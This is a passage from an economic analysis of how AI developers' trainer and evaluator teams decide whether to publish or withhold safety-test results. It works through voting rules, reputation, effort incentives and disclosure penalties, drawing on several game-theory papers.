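A rule can also leave the decision partly to chance, which makes it possible to change a member's power gradually. Let a be the probability that the team publishes when only the trainers want to, and b the probability that it publishes when only the evaluators want to. The team always withholds (0, 0). It withholds (1, 0) with probability 1 − a, and (0, 1) with probability 1 − b. The silence beliefs are therefore

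trainers: (1 − a) / (3 − a − b)

evaluators: (1 − b) / (3 − a − b).

The unilateral rule sets both a and b to 1, and the consensus rule sets both to 0. If the trainers lead, a is 1 and b is 0.

Suppose the company starts from consensus and raises a to 0.5. The trainers' silence belief drops from 0.33 to 0.2, and the evaluators' rises to 0.4. Trainers with a 1 can now get it published half the time even if the evaluators object, so silence is stronger evidence that the trainers have a 0. In general, members whose recommendations count for more take more blame (a lower silence belief) when the team stays silent (Onuchic and Ramos, Corollary 2).

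If the company raises b to 0.5 as well, both silence beliefs are 0.25, lower than under consensus. By Corollary 1, everyone takes more blame as the rule moves towards the unilateral one. All members can take the maximum blame at once, because the total is not fixed.

Both corollaries follow from Proposition 1, which compares rule changes by the share of the remaining chance of silence they remove. A member's silence belief cannot rise if the change removes at least as large a share when that member favours publication as it ever does when the member opposes publication. The proposition covers small changes from an equilibrium in which nobody is indifferent. A large change might lead members to vote differently, although it doesn't in the two-team example.

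Blame here means inferring that someone's result was poor. The observer does not punish concealment itself and cannot tell who argued for it. After a cyberattack finding under the consensus rule, the evaluators vote to publish and the trainers block them. The observer then rates both groups at 1/3, whereas publication would have given the evaluators 1 and the trainers 0.

This protection depends on keeping the recommendations confidential. If observers could see who objected, an objection would reveal that a team had a 0, and the trainers would be no better off than if the finding had been disclosed. A developer that wanted to keep the consensus rule but weaken the incentive to hide results could therefore publish the objectors' names, even without publishing the results.

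The observer also has to know the rule. Suppose the public believes that the evaluators can publish on their own, when in fact the trainers can block them. The public would take silence as proof that the evaluators had a 0, even when they had a 1 and the trainers blocked it. If a developer announces that its evaluation team can publish independently, the team therefore has a reason to make sure that it really can, since it would otherwise be blamed for silence it could not prevent.

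### When full disclosure rests on plausible beliefs

Full disclosure is an equilibrium under every decision rule, but Onuchic and Ramos doubt that observers would hold the beliefs needed to sustain it when a team decides by consensus.

Under the consensus rule, full disclosure requires both silence beliefs to be 0, meaning that the observer concludes from silence that both teams did badly. If the silence belief about a team were higher, that team would block any result worth 0 to it. But one objection is enough to cause silence, so if the trainers objected because they had a 0, the evaluators might still have had a 1. As long as each team votes only on its own value, no pattern of votes would justify a belief of 0 about both.

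Occasional mistakes could break the equilibrium. Suppose both teams mean to publish everything, but a team with a 0 rarely objects by accident. Silence is then about twice as likely after (0, 0), when either team could make the mistake, as after (0, 1) or (1, 0), so the silence beliefs are 1/4. That is better than 0, so teams with a 0 begin to object on purpose, and the beliefs settle at 1/3.

The leader rule does not have this problem. An observer who sees silence can suppose that the trainers had a 0 and withheld it. The observer's beliefs are then 0 for the trainers and 1/2 for the evaluators. Given these beliefs, the trainers gain nothing from silence, and the evaluators have no power to impose it.

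Theorem 2 gives the general condition. A full-disclosure equilibrium with plausible beliefs exists if and only if the rule does not require more agreement to publish a result than to conceal it. If the team publishes whenever at least k of its n members are in favour, publishing takes k votes and blocking takes n − k + 1. Full disclosure is then plausible when k is no larger than n − k + 1, or in other words when

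k ≤ (n + 1) / 2.

The paper prints the limit in Corollary 3 as n/2. The two versions agree for even-sized teams, but the printed one leaves out bare majorities in odd-sized teams, such as two votes out of three, which satisfy Theorem 2. The corollary also confirms that full disclosure is the only outcome if and only if k is 1.

The table shows the equilibrium with the most withholding for a team of three. Each member's value is again 0 or 1 with equal probability, independent of the other members' values.

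| Votes needed to publish | Share of results the team publishes | Silence belief for each member | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/8 | 0 | The only outcome |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Possible, with plausible beliefs |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/7 | Possible, but only with implausible beliefs |

If one vote is enough to disclose, the team stays silent only in the remaining eighth of cases, when everyone has a 0, and the observer can infer this. If two votes are needed, full disclosure is plausible but not certain, because the equilibrium in which the observer takes silence to mean that each member has a 1/4 chance of having a 1 is equally consistent.

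Vetoes do more damage as the team grows. Ten members who decide by consensus would publish only one result in 1,024, and silence would lower each member's reputation from 0.5 to about 0.4995. If many organisations run a joint evaluation and each can veto publication, observers will see almost no results and will have almost no reason to blame any one organisation for the silence.

The plausibility test is open to doubt because it assumes that members vote only on their own values. Real team members might be more willing to object to disclosing a result that is bad for everyone, perhaps because they expect less resistance. An observer who knew this would have more reason to assume the worst about all of them.

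### Committees that decide for the public

Other economists have studied how reputation affects committees that choose a policy or a project. As with team disclosure, outsiders have to judge individuals by a group decision, but these committees have no verifiable evidence to publish or withhold.

Levy (2005), in *Decision making in committees*, studies committees whose members have career concerns, comparing those that reveal only their decision with those that also reveal how each member voted. When votes are secret, members tend to vote for the outcome that the voting rule already favors. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, the rule already favors rejection, and members vote against reforms more often. When the public can see individual votes, this effect disappears and the committee becomes more likely to accept reforms.

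If an AI developer required a supermajority to delay a product launch and kept the votes secret, a similar effect would make members less willing to vote for delay. But Levy also finds that a secret vote can lead to better decisions than a public one if the committee combines it with the right voting rule.

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a committee of experts who care about making a good decision and about appearing well informed. They share their private information before they vote. Concern for reputation leads them to present a united front to the public and makes the unconventional decision more attractive.

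A small example shows why agreement looks good. Suppose each of two experts has a one-half probability of being well informed. A well-informed expert always judges a project correctly, while an uninformed one is right half the time. The chance that a given expert is well informed rises to 60% if the public sees the two agree and falls to 33% if it sees them disagree. Both experts therefore gain by keeping a disagreement private.

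Now suppose that good and bad projects are equally common, but bad ones do so much harm that the committee should go ahead only if both experts are in favour. If the committee goes ahead, the public infers that the experts agreed and puts the chance that each is well informed at 60%. If it rejects the project, the experts may have disagreed, so the public puts that chance at only 45%. Experts who care enough about their reputations will therefore be tempted to approve a project they have doubts about.

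Visser and Swank find that reputational concerns also lead these experts to distort the information they share with each other, and to vote strategically, when their preferences differ considerably from those of the person with the deciding vote. The best voting rule balances an honest exchange of information against having a deciding voter who wants what the public wants. In the model of Onuchic and Ramos, by contrast, all members see the same result and nobody can distort it, so the team decides only whether to release it.

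A committee finds it harder to present a united front when outsiders can see more than its decision. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, found in an experiment that evaluators' assessments contained considerably more information about members' abilities when evaluators saw the committee's statements as well as its decisions. If an AI developer's safety committee publishes only an agreed conclusion, outsiders lose the same kind of information, including any sign that members interpreted the test results differently.

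## Theory: how withholding results can raise effort

A team that hides its failures tells outsiders less about its members, but the members may work harder as a result. Onuchic and Ramos show how by adding a stage of work before the vote on disclosure. After the disclosure rule is set, each member secretly decides whether to make an effort, at a fixed personal cost. Effort makes good results more likely for that member, for colleagues, or for both.

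The observer never learns who worked. If the observer expects everyone to work, they interpret a withheld result on that assumption, even when somebody has shirked.

### Direct gain and misattributed blame

Suppose that a member's colleagues all work and the observer expects this member to work too. Lemma 3 of Onuchic and Ramos splits the member's incentive into two parts, which add up:

direct gain = E(v | work) − E(v | shirk)

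misattributed blame = P(silence | shirk) × [E(v | silence, shirk) − E(v | silence, work)].

Here v is the member's reputational value, E is an average, P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The member works if the total is at least the cost of effort.

Under full disclosure, a member's whole incentive to work is the direct gain, meaning the improvement in their own results. Partial disclosure adds a second part, which Onuchic and Ramos call "misattributed skepticism" in their 2024 slides. It arises because the observer assumes the member worked, and so after silence gives them the silence belief, E(v | silence, work). If the member shirked, the accurate figure would be E(v | silence, shirk). When the accurate figure is higher than the silence belief, a shirker gets too much blame, which is an extra reason to work. When it is lower, silence hides some of the damage and the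 shirker gets too little blame.

### Helping oneself and helping a colleague

The trainers and evaluators again serve as the example, with independent values of 0 or 1. If both teams put in effort, each has a 0.5 chance of a 1, so under the consensus rule, an observer who sees no report believes each team has a 1/3 chance of a 1.

Suppose first that the trainers' effort goes into training the model more carefully. This effort raises their own chance of a 1 from 0.25 to 0.5, a direct gain of 0.25, and leaves the evaluators' chance at 0.5. Under the unilateral rule, silence means that both teams have a 0, whether or not the trainers worked. There is no misattributed blame, so the incentive is also 0.25.

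Under the consensus rule, the calculation takes four steps:

1. If the trainers shirk, both teams have a 1 with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The team is silent the rest of the time, with probability 0.875.
2. The trainers have a 1 that the evaluators block with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Their true average after silence is therefore 0.125/0.875 = 1/7.
3. The observer believes 1/3, which is too generous. Misattributed blame is 0.875 × (1/7 − 1/3) = −0.167.
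4. The incentive is 0.25 − 0.167 = 0.083.

Now suppose that the trainers instead spend their effort documenting the model, so that the evaluators know where to look for faults. This raises the evaluators' chance of a 1 from 0.25 to 0.5 and leaves the trainers' own chance at 0.5. The direct gain is zero, and so is the incentive under the unilateral rule. Under consensus:

1. If the trainers shirk, the team is again silent with probability 0.875.
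2. The trainers have a 1 that the evaluators block with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so their true average after silence is 0.375/0.875 = 3/7.
3. The observer still believes 1/3, which is now too harsh. Misattributed blame is 0.875 × (3/7 − 1/3) = 0.083, and this is the whole incentive.

The same method gives the incentives when the trainers lead. In each column, both teams' effort is of the same kind.

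| Disclosure rule | Effort helps the team that makes it | Effort helps the other team |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | 0.25 | 0 |
| Trainers lead | 0.25 for trainers, 0.125 for evaluators | 0 for both |
| Consensus | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The two consensus figures are equal because the trainers gain the same amount from improving either team's chance of success. Under that rule, their reputation is 1 if both teams succeed and 1/3 otherwise. An extra success for one team therefore matters only if the other team also succeeds, which happens half the time, and it then raises their reputation by 2/3. Each figure is 0.25 × 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.083.

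The evaluators gain 0.25 from the trainers' help, so under consensus the trainers get back only a third of that benefit. If documenting the model costs the trainers 0.15, they will not do it under any of these rules, although the two teams together would gain from it.

### Matching the rule to the work

Proposition 2 of Onuchic and Ramos generalises the two examples. If effort improves only a member's own results, the unilateral rule motivates at least as much effort as any other rule. If effort improves only colleagues' results, consensus motivates strictly more effort than any rule under which some member can publish alone. A member who can publish alone has a reputation that fully reflects their own results, so they gain nothing by helping colleagues.

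Most work benefits both the team that does it and the other team. Suppose that shirking trainers damage their own chance with probability α and the evaluators' chance with probability 1 − α. The incentive to work is 0.25α under the unilateral rule and a constant 0.083 under consensus. The unilateral rule therefore motivates better when more than a third of the benefit goes to the team that does the work. Proposition 3 shows that such a cutoff always exists, but its value depends on the case.

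Consensus also suits effort that ties the teams' results together, such as maintaining test software that both use. Suppose that when both teams maintain it, both succeed 70% of the time, both fail 25% of the time, and each succeeds alone 2.5% of the time. If either team neglects it, all four outcomes are equally likely. The unilateral rule gives an incentive of 0.725 − 0.5 = 0.225. Under consensus, the silence belief is 0.025/0.3 = 0.083, but after neglect a team's true success rate when results are withheld is 1/3. This gap adds 0.75 × (1/3 − 0.083) = 0.19 to the incentive, for a total of about 0.41.

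Neglect makes the two teams' results differ more often, so one team's failure often keeps the other's success from being published. The observer expects the results to match, so they take silence as strong evidence that both teams failed. According to Proposition 4, if effort makes the results correlated enough, every rule under which nobody can publish alone motivates effort better than the unilateral rule.

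Proposition 6 finds the best rule for two similar members with only two possible values each. Let ρ be the probability that both fail divided by the probability that exactly one does. Let σ be the chance that, when exactly one member succeeds, it is the member whose effort we are considering. If shirking raises ρ, the best rule is either unilateral or consensus, and it is unilateral when

σ(shirk) / σ(work) ≤ (1 + ρ(shirk)) / (1 + ρ(work)).

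In the first two examples, ρ is 0.75 after shirking and 0.5 otherwise, so the right-hand side is about 1.17. The left-hand side is 0.5 when the trainers' effort helps themselves and 1.5 when it helps the evaluators, which gives the same ranking as the table.

If shirking lowers ρ, the best rule may lie between unilateral and consensus publication. Suppose that when both teams work, both succeed 50% of the time, both fail 25% of the time, and each succeeds alone 12.5% of the time. If the trainers shirk, both succeed 25% of the time, both fail 25% of the time, the trainers succeed alone 20% of the time, and the evaluators succeed alone 30% of the time. The trainers' incentive to work is then 0.175 under the unilateral rule and 0.188 under consensus. It peaks at 0.192 if the teams publish with 42% probability when only one of them wants to, but this gain over consensus is hardly large enough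 to justify randomizing.

In general, the best rule requires less agreement to publish when effort brings more benefit to the person making it, and more agreement when effort ties results together more. The wording on one of the 2024 slides reverses the rule for self-benefiting effort, contradicting the formula on the same slide.

Onuchic and Ramos connect the unilateral rule with "radically transparent" companies, and consensus with companies that refuse to play "the blame game". They mention the blameless post-mortems that technology firms hold after failures. The comparison is loose, because people have to share the facts about a failure to understand it, so a blameless post-mortem is closer to publishing a result without saying who did what than to withholding it. Onuchic and Ramos suggest testing whether transparent cultures are rarer where people depend more on each other's work. They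 do not test this themselves, and they warn that both transparency and dependence are hard to measure.

### Larger teams need fewer vetoes

For helpful work, Proposition 2 ranks consensus only above rules that let one member publish alone, so it does not show that consensus is the best rule. For example, in a team of three, each member's effort might raise each colleague's chance of a 1 from 0.25 to 0.5 and leave the member's own chance at 0.5.

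| Votes needed to publish | Incentive to help colleagues |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.054 |

A simple majority works best here. In a team of ten with the same kind of effort, the incentive is about 0.086 if publication takes six votes and 0.0005 if it takes all ten. Requiring all ten votes nearly eliminates the incentive because the team will almost certainly stay silent however much any one member helps.

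Onuchic and Ramos find consistent results for larger teams. In their model where each member's result can take two values, if effort helps only colleagues or makes results more correlated, any rule that requires more than one vote to publish gives members more incentive to exert effort than letting any one member publish. In their simulations of ten-member teams, the best voting threshold rises as effort correlates results more and falls as effort improves a member's own result more. A developer that wants its evaluators to help each other therefore has a reason to stop any one of them from publishing alone, but in a larger team it has little reason to give each of them a veto.

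### Full effort in some equilibria

When Onuchic and Ramos say that one rule dominates another, they are comparing the costs at which some equilibrium sustains everyone's effort. The same rule may also have equilibria with less effort.

Full disclosure is an equilibrium under every rule, so the incentive for effort that helps oneself can be 0.25 under consensus too, if the observer assumes the worst about a team that withholds its results. The advantage of the unilateral rule is that full disclosure is the only equilibrium. Under consensus, full disclosure returns the incentive for effort that helps a colleague to 0, so the benefit of consensus depends on observers expecting the team to withhold its failures.

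The incentive to work also depends on how much effort the observer expects. Suppose that effort helps only the other team, the rule is consensus, and the observer expects neither team to work. Each team's chance of a 1 is then 0.25, and the silence belief is 0.2. Trainers who help anyway gain only if their own team has a 1, so their incentive is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If effort costs 0.07, there are two equilibria. Both teams work if the observer expects them to, because the incentive is then 0.083, and neither works if the observer expects no effort, because the incentive is then only 0.05. Switching to consensus might therefore change nothing in a team whose members have never helped each other.

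This comparison also makes the simplifying assumption that the value of each published result is fixed, however hard the observer thinks the team worked. The employers in Holmström's model would subtract the effort they expected, so they would give a team with a reputation for idleness more credit for the same success. This objection applies less to Lemma 3, because the lemma concerns one person who shirks in secret while the observer's expectations stay the same.

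### When people misjudge the rule or doubt it

The model assumes that the employer knows the disclosure rule, and some mistakes about it do more harm than others. Suppose the trainers' effort helps only the evaluators and the rule is consensus. The trainers' incentive is then 0.125 × (1 − silence belief), provided that teams with a 0 object to publication. If the employer ignores the silence and keeps rating the trainers at 0.5, the incentive falls from 0.083 to 0.063. If the employer wrongly thinks that either team could have published alone, silence lowers the trainers' rating to 0 and the incentive rises to 0.125. But the trainers' average reputation would then be 0.25 instead of the 0.5 they deserve. Teams with a 0 would also gain nothing by objecting, and if they stopped objecting, the incentive to help would vanish.

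The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the observer believes that both teams must agree to publish, but either team can in fact publish alone. The observer rates a silent team at 1/3. Trainers with a 0 keep the 1/3 rating if the evaluators also fail, but drop to 0 if the evaluators succeed and publish. The trainers' incentive to help is now 0.25 × 0.5 × (0 − 1/3) = −0.042, so they would rather see the evaluators fail.

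An evaluation team's members might spend most of their time checking each other's tests and maintaining shared tools. The observers would be their future employers, who could know the disclosure rule only if they knew that the team had a result and how many members it took to block it. A developer could publish the rule and a list of completed tests, but an employer reading a job application may look at neither. The calculation above suggests that such inattention would weaken the incentive to help without destroying it. The developer should worry less about this than about announcing a veto that its staff can easily get around.

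While they work, members must also expect the rule to hold when the result arrives, perhaps months later. Suppose they believe there is a 50% chance that a manager, a regulator or a leak will make each withheld result public. The results that stay hidden are a random half of the withheld results, so the silence belief is still 1/3, but the incentive to help a colleague halves to 0.042. Similarly, under the unilateral rule, if managers secretly suppress half of all results and the observer takes silence to mean a 0, the incentive for effort that helps oneself falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

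Evaluators may also be tempted to break a consensus rule. An evaluator who has a 1 and whose colleague blocks publication can raise their own reputation from 1/3 to 1 by leaking the result. The leak may hurt the colleagues whose help made the success possible. The developer would need to settle the rule before work begins, decide who can override it, and follow it even after an embarrassing result. These steps protect only effort and don't help a public that needs the withheld findings.

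### Naming one person responsible

Managers often deal with shirking in a team by making one person answerable for the result. In *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, Li and Schnedler (2025) find that this can work only if everyone else on the team is safe from punishment.

In their model, a boss sees whether a project succeeded but not who did what. The project needs work from at least two people. One person, chosen at random, gets the first opportunity to take charge, which means contributing and asking the others for help. If that person declines, the opportunity passes to someone else, until somebody accepts or everyone has declined. The boss has promised each person a bonus and can withhold it if the project fails, but dislikes punishing anyone who was not responsible.

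A person is really responsible only if they caused the failure when others could still expect them to bring about success. Li and Schnedler prove that at most one person can meet this condition. If nobody takes charge, the really responsible person is the last one who had the chance, because everyone before them could count on somebody else to do it.

Suppose four evaluators share responsibility for a report, each has a bonus worth 10, and wrongly withholding a bonus causes the boss discomfort equivalent to 30. If the report never appears, each evaluator has a one-in-four chance of having been last, so withholding any one bonus would be wrong with probability 3/4. Withholding it saves the boss 10 but brings an expected discomfort of 30 × 3/4 = 22.5, so the boss pays everybody. The evaluators foresee this, so nobody takes charge. Li and Schnedler call this reputation free riding. It arises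 even though the evaluators can communicate perfectly well and would all respond to a request for help.

Now suppose the boss names one evaluator and can withhold only that person's bonus. The other three have no reason to take charge, so the named evaluator cannot wait for them. If the report isn't delivered, the boss knows whom to blame and can feel justified in withholding the bonus. The named evaluator therefore takes charge and asks the others for help, and they give it.

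If the boss could still punish anyone, naming one person would not stop all four from free riding. Protecting the other three works, even though this boss would not have wanted to punish them anyway, because it stops the named evaluator from passing responsibility on to them.

Naming someone is also useless in three other situations. If colleagues ignore requests for help, the named person cannot deliver the report alone. If only one member can persuade the others to contribute, that person is already responsible. A boss who does not mind punishing innocent people does not need to name anyone, because withholding everyone's bonus after a failure is enough, as Holmström showed in 1982.

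The main model also leaves out bad luck. Li and Schnedler note that if chance affects the outcome, its effect must not be too strong, and the boss must accept that the named person will sometimes be blamed unfairly. This is a serious limitation for AI evaluations, where even a careful team may miss a fault.

Li and Schnedler's responsible person differs from the leader in Onuchic and Ramos, who decides whether to publish. Letting the trainers make that decision gave neither team a reason to help the other. Li and Schnedler's boss controls the punishment and can promise to spare people, whereas outside employers draw conclusions from what they see and have made no promises.

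An AI developer could still use both ideas in an evaluation team whose members mostly help each other. It could make one person responsible for getting an evaluation done, and guarantee that a failure will not affect the others' pay or promotion. The team could vote separately on what outsiders see. But management would have to know whether the evaluation had failed, so the team could not withhold results from management.

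## Theory: unequal stakes and weak verification in safety reporting

Onuchic and Ramos built their model for teams in general, such as start-up founders and congressional committees. Safety findings at an AI developer do not fit all its assumptions. A finding often helps one team by hurting another, and whoever publishes it may suffer for doing so. Outsiders can seldom check a company's favourable claims. The calculations below change these assumptions one at a time. They use illustrative numbers and extend the model to a case Onuchic and Ramos do not discuss.

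### Caring more and failing more often

"Unequal stakes" can mean that one team cares more about its reputation or that one team is more likely to receive bad news, but only the second difference changes what the team publishes.

Suppose the trainers care three times as much about their reputation as the evaluators do. When they vote, they compare three times the value of the result with three times their silence belief. The larger side is still larger, so they vote as before. But caring more does make them work harder. Under consensus, the incentive to help a colleague in the earlier example rises from 0.083 to 0.25.

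Now suppose both teams care equally, but the evaluators have a 0.9 chance of a good result and the trainers only a 0.5 chance, independently of each other. Under the consensus rule, they publish when both succeed, which happens 45% of the time. Silence covers the other 55%:

- In 45% of all cases, the evaluators have a 1 and the trainers block it. The evaluators' silence belief is 0.45/0.55 = 0.82.
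- In 5% of all cases, the trainers have a 1 and the evaluators block it. The trainers' silence belief is 0.05/0.55 = 0.09.

Observers blame the trainers for almost every silence, because the trainers are much more likely to have objected. The evaluators, who are the more successful team, therefore have a stronger reason to hide their failures. Evaluators with a result of 0 gain 0.82 by blocking publication, compared with 0.09 for trainers with the same result.

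The teams also have unequal incentives to help each other. Suppose each team can raise the other's chance of success by 0.25. The increase benefits the helper only when the helper also succeeds, so helping is worth 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.91 = 0.11 to the trainers and 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.04 to the evaluators. The evaluators therefore have less reason to help, even though the trainers need help more.

### When one team's credit is the other's blame

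Suppose most results are like the cyberattack finding, in that they help one team and hurt the other:

| Trainers' value | Evaluators' value | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | The evaluators find a serious fault |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | Months of testing turn up nothing |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | The evaluators confirm that the trainers fixed a subtle fault |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | A late rerun exposes a fault that both teams missed |

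Each team still has an even chance of a 1, but under consensus they publish only when both have a 1, which happens 5% of the time. When nothing is published, observers put the probability that a given team has a 1 at 0.45/0.95 = 0.47, compared with 0.50 before the test. Silence barely hurts each team's reputation, because observers expect it whatever result a team gets.

Under the unilateral rule, observers learn everything, because the evaluators publish the faults they find, the trainers publish the clean results, and observers can infer from silence that both teams did badly.

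If the trainers lead, they publish only half of the results. When they withhold a result, observers who know about this policy rate the trainers at 0 and the evaluators at 0.9. The observers can tell that the result was bad for the trainers and that the evaluators probably found something, but they don't learn what it was, which a customer deciding whether to connect the model to a bank's computers would need to know.

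Consensus also loses most of its advantage in motivating effort. Suppose careless evaluators miss some faults, which moves a probability of 0.2 from the first row of the table to the second. This lowers their average reputation by 0.2 under the unilateral rule but does not change it under consensus, because the team withholds the result in both rows. The same is true of trainers whose carelessness moves probability from the second row to the first.

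Under consensus, a team still gains from work that produces a success for both teams, but such successes are rare here. Even if one team's effort produced all of them, that team would gain only 0.05 × 0.53 = 0.026.

This does not contradict Onuchic and Ramos's finding that consensus motivates people to help their colleagues. Onuchic and Ramos assume that effort never makes the distribution of results worse for anyone on the team. An evaluator who finds a fault makes the result worse for the trainers, so Onuchic and Ramos's ranking of disclosure rules does not apply to this work.

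### The cost of speaking

A right to publish is worth less to evaluators if using it might lose them a promotion, their colleagues' goodwill or their jobs. We can measure this loss on the same scale as reputation, so that a loss of 1 equals the difference between the best reputation and the worst.

Suppose the unilateral rule lets either team publish alone, but observers expect silence whatever the result. After silence, their belief about each team is then 0.5, so a team with a 1 gains 0.5 by publishing. If the act of publishing reduces a team's payoff by 0.5 or more, both teams stay silent even under this rule.

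Full disclosure is also possible whenever the penalty for disclosing is below 1. If observers expect teams to publish their good results, they rate a silent team at 0, so a team with a result of 1 gains 1 by disclosing it. Two companies with the same rule and the same penalties could therefore behave quite differently, depending on what observers expect.

Much smaller penalties can be enough to keep a fault hidden if they fall on only one team. A company is unlikely to punish its trainers for announcing a clean result. If the trainers can speak freely, they publish every result that is worth 1 to them. So when the trainers say nothing, observers may already suspect that the evaluators found a fault and rate the evaluators at 0.9. Publishing the fault would then gain the evaluators only 0.1, and a penalty just above 0.1 can keep them quiet.

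Once speaking carries a penalty, how much people care about their reputations does matter. An evaluator who cares twice as much will accept twice the penalty for speaking. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, find the same effect in a model where several interested parties each hold their own evidence. They find the reverse when hiding evidence is penalized, because a given fine is less likely to deter someone who cares a lot about persuading others.

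Their main result concerns what happens when another source of evidence appears. Their model applies when a developer and an outside evaluator run separate tests on the same AI model, but not when two teams share one result. A simplified example shows the mechanism.

Suppose a developer's tests imply a 0.6 chance that its model is safe, and the developer wants the public to believe that chance is high. If it stays silent, the public will put the chance at 0.4. Publishing lowers the developer's payoff by 0.2, so it is indifferent between publishing, which gives it 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and staying silent, which also gives it 0.4.

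Now suppose an outside evaluator also tests the model and has a 50% chance of settling the question publicly. If it does, the developer expects the public's belief to average 0.6. Silence is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 on average, which is better than publishing. The developer expects the evaluator to correct some of the public's pessimism, and it avoids the cost of publishing.

The effect reverses if the law punishes hiding evidence. Suppose the developer's tests imply a 0.4 chance of safety, the public would put the chance at 0.6 if the developer stayed silent, and the penalty for hiding is 0.2. The developer is again indifferent, since publishing and hiding are both worth 0.4. The outside evaluator lowers the public's average belief after silence to 0.5, so hiding is worth 0.3 and the developer publishes.

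Kartik and colleagues prove that this holds whether the parties want the public to reach the same conclusion or opposite ones. When disclosure is costly, adding a second party can even leave the public less well informed. More outside testing therefore does not always lead an AI developer to disclose more evidence. In this model, it does so if the developer expects hiding evidence to cost more than publishing it.

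Governments sometimes punish failures to disclose. Kartik and colleagues cite the case of the carmaker Honda, which US road safety regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

### Claims that outsiders can rarely check

Kartik and colleagues make the usual assumption that nobody fakes evidence. They justify it by supposing that a false report would bring a large penalty if anyone discovered it. The penalty needed to deter faking depends on how often outsiders discover false reports.

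Suppose a false favourable claim is worth g to the company. Outsiders catch it with probability v, in which case the company loses the gain and pays a penalty P. Lying does not pay if

(1 − v)g − vP ≤ 0,

which means that

P ≥ g(1 − v) / v.

If outsiders catch half of all false claims, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain. If they catch a tenth, it has to be at least nine times the gain, and if they catch one in a hundred, at least 99 times. Better checking can replace some of the punishment, since doubling v from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the necessary penalty from nine times the gain to four.

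The same calculation applies to hiding a result. When stakes are opposed, a team with a 0 gains 0.47 by staying silent under consensus. If outsiders discover one hidden result in ten and then rate the team at 0, the additional penalty needed to deter hiding is at least 0.47 × 9, or about 4.2. That is more than four times the difference between the best and worst reputations, so losing the reputation at stake in this one result cannot be a large enough penalty. The penalty would have to come from fines, broken contracts or damage to the rest of a career.

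If penalties are too low, honest teams suffer too. Suppose half of all models are sound, every trainer says that theirs is, and outsiders expose a tenth of the false claims. The share of surviving claims that is true is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45) = 0.53. Trainers with a sound model therefore have a rating of 0.53, when it would be 1 if nobody could lie.

Weak verification is a bigger problem for claims that a system has no faults than for claims that it has one, because a test log can prove a fault but not its absence. Letting evaluators publish what they find is therefore more important than letting trainers publish clean results.

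Trainers with a sound model can even benefit from this. They can't prove that their model is safe, but the silence of evaluators who are free to speak is fairly good evidence that it is. If observers know that the evaluators would publish any fault they found, silence leaves only the second and fourth rows of the earlier table, and observers rate the trainers at 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. Under consensus, observers would rate the same trainers at 0.47.

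### When outsiders know neither the rule nor the tests

So far, we have assumed that observers know a result exists and how the teams decide whether to publish it. The public usually knows neither about a company. As in Dye's model, a company that is hiding a result can then look like one that has none.

The table below assumes opposed stakes and no cost of speaking. Where outsiders are unsure whether a test took place, or whether the rule is unilateral or consensus, they consider both possibilities equally likely.

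| What outsiders know | Silence belief for each team |
|---|---|
| A test took place, and either team can publish | 0 |
| A test took place, but the rule is unknown | 0.45 |
| Either team can publish, but there may have been no test | 0.48 |
| Neither the rule nor whether a test took place | 0.48 |

Not knowing just one of the two facts is enough to remove nearly all the blame for silence. When only the rule is unknown, silence is 19 times as common under consensus as under the unilateral rule, so an observer who sees silence concludes that one team probably had a veto. A company that lets its evaluators publish freely but does not say so therefore gets little credit for its openness.

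Evaluators are also less willing to publish when outsiders know less. A team with a 1 gains 1 by publishing if outsiders know both facts, but only about 0.52 if they know neither. A penalty of 0.6 would then silence evaluators who might have published if outsiders had known more.

A developer can tell outsiders its disclosure rule and which tests it has run. But if it lists the tests after seeing the results, it can leave out the embarrassing ones, and outsiders still can't tell whether it is hiding bad results. Publishing the list before testing begins prevents this, although someone still has to check that the developer ran no other tests.

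### Effort against public information

Onuchic and Ramos rank disclosure rules by how much effort they motivate. The observer in their model forms beliefs but does not use the AI system or live with its consequences. A regulator or a user has to weigh any improvement in the team's work against the findings the team withholds.

In the earlier example of two teams whose effort helps only each other, suppose that effort costs 0.07 and that a 0 for the trainers means the model is dangerous. Under consensus, both teams can be willing to work, and then half of the models are dangerous, but the trainers veto every report of a dangerous model. Under the unilateral rule, neither team works and three quarters of the models are dangerous, but the public learns about every dangerous one.

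Which is better depends on how much harm a warning prevents. If it prevents a share w of the harm from a dangerous model, the unilateral rule does less harm overall when

0.75 × (1 − w) < 0.5,

or when w is more than one third. If users can simply stop using the dangerous feature, the warning is probably worth more than the extra effort. If the danger comes from criminals who already have a copy of the model, a warning may do little.

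A regulator could respond to consensus by treating silence as a bad result and blocking every model without a published report. In the example, this would stop all the dangerous models, which are half of the total, but also half of the sound ones. With opposed stakes, it would stop 95% of all models, including 90% of the sound ones.

The trade-off exists only when the teams' main task is to help each other. If their main task is to find faults that embarrass colleagues, consensus both discourages the work and hides the result.

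### Candour and the wrong kind of transparency

Defenders of confidentiality often argue that staff speak more honestly in private. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1974, in a case arising from the Watergate scandal. It reasoned that officials who expect their remarks to become public may worry about appearances and give worse advice.

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, works out when this is true for an expert who cares about appearing competent. The model distinguishes between letting outsiders see the consequence of the expert's action, which is useful, and letting them see the action itself, which can be harmful.

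One of Prat's examples translates easily to AI evaluation. An evaluator has to judge whether a model is dangerous, when it is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Half of all evaluators are able, but nobody knows which ones. Able evaluators always recognise a dangerous model, but they are right about a safe model only half the time. The other evaluators are right half the time about both kinds of model.

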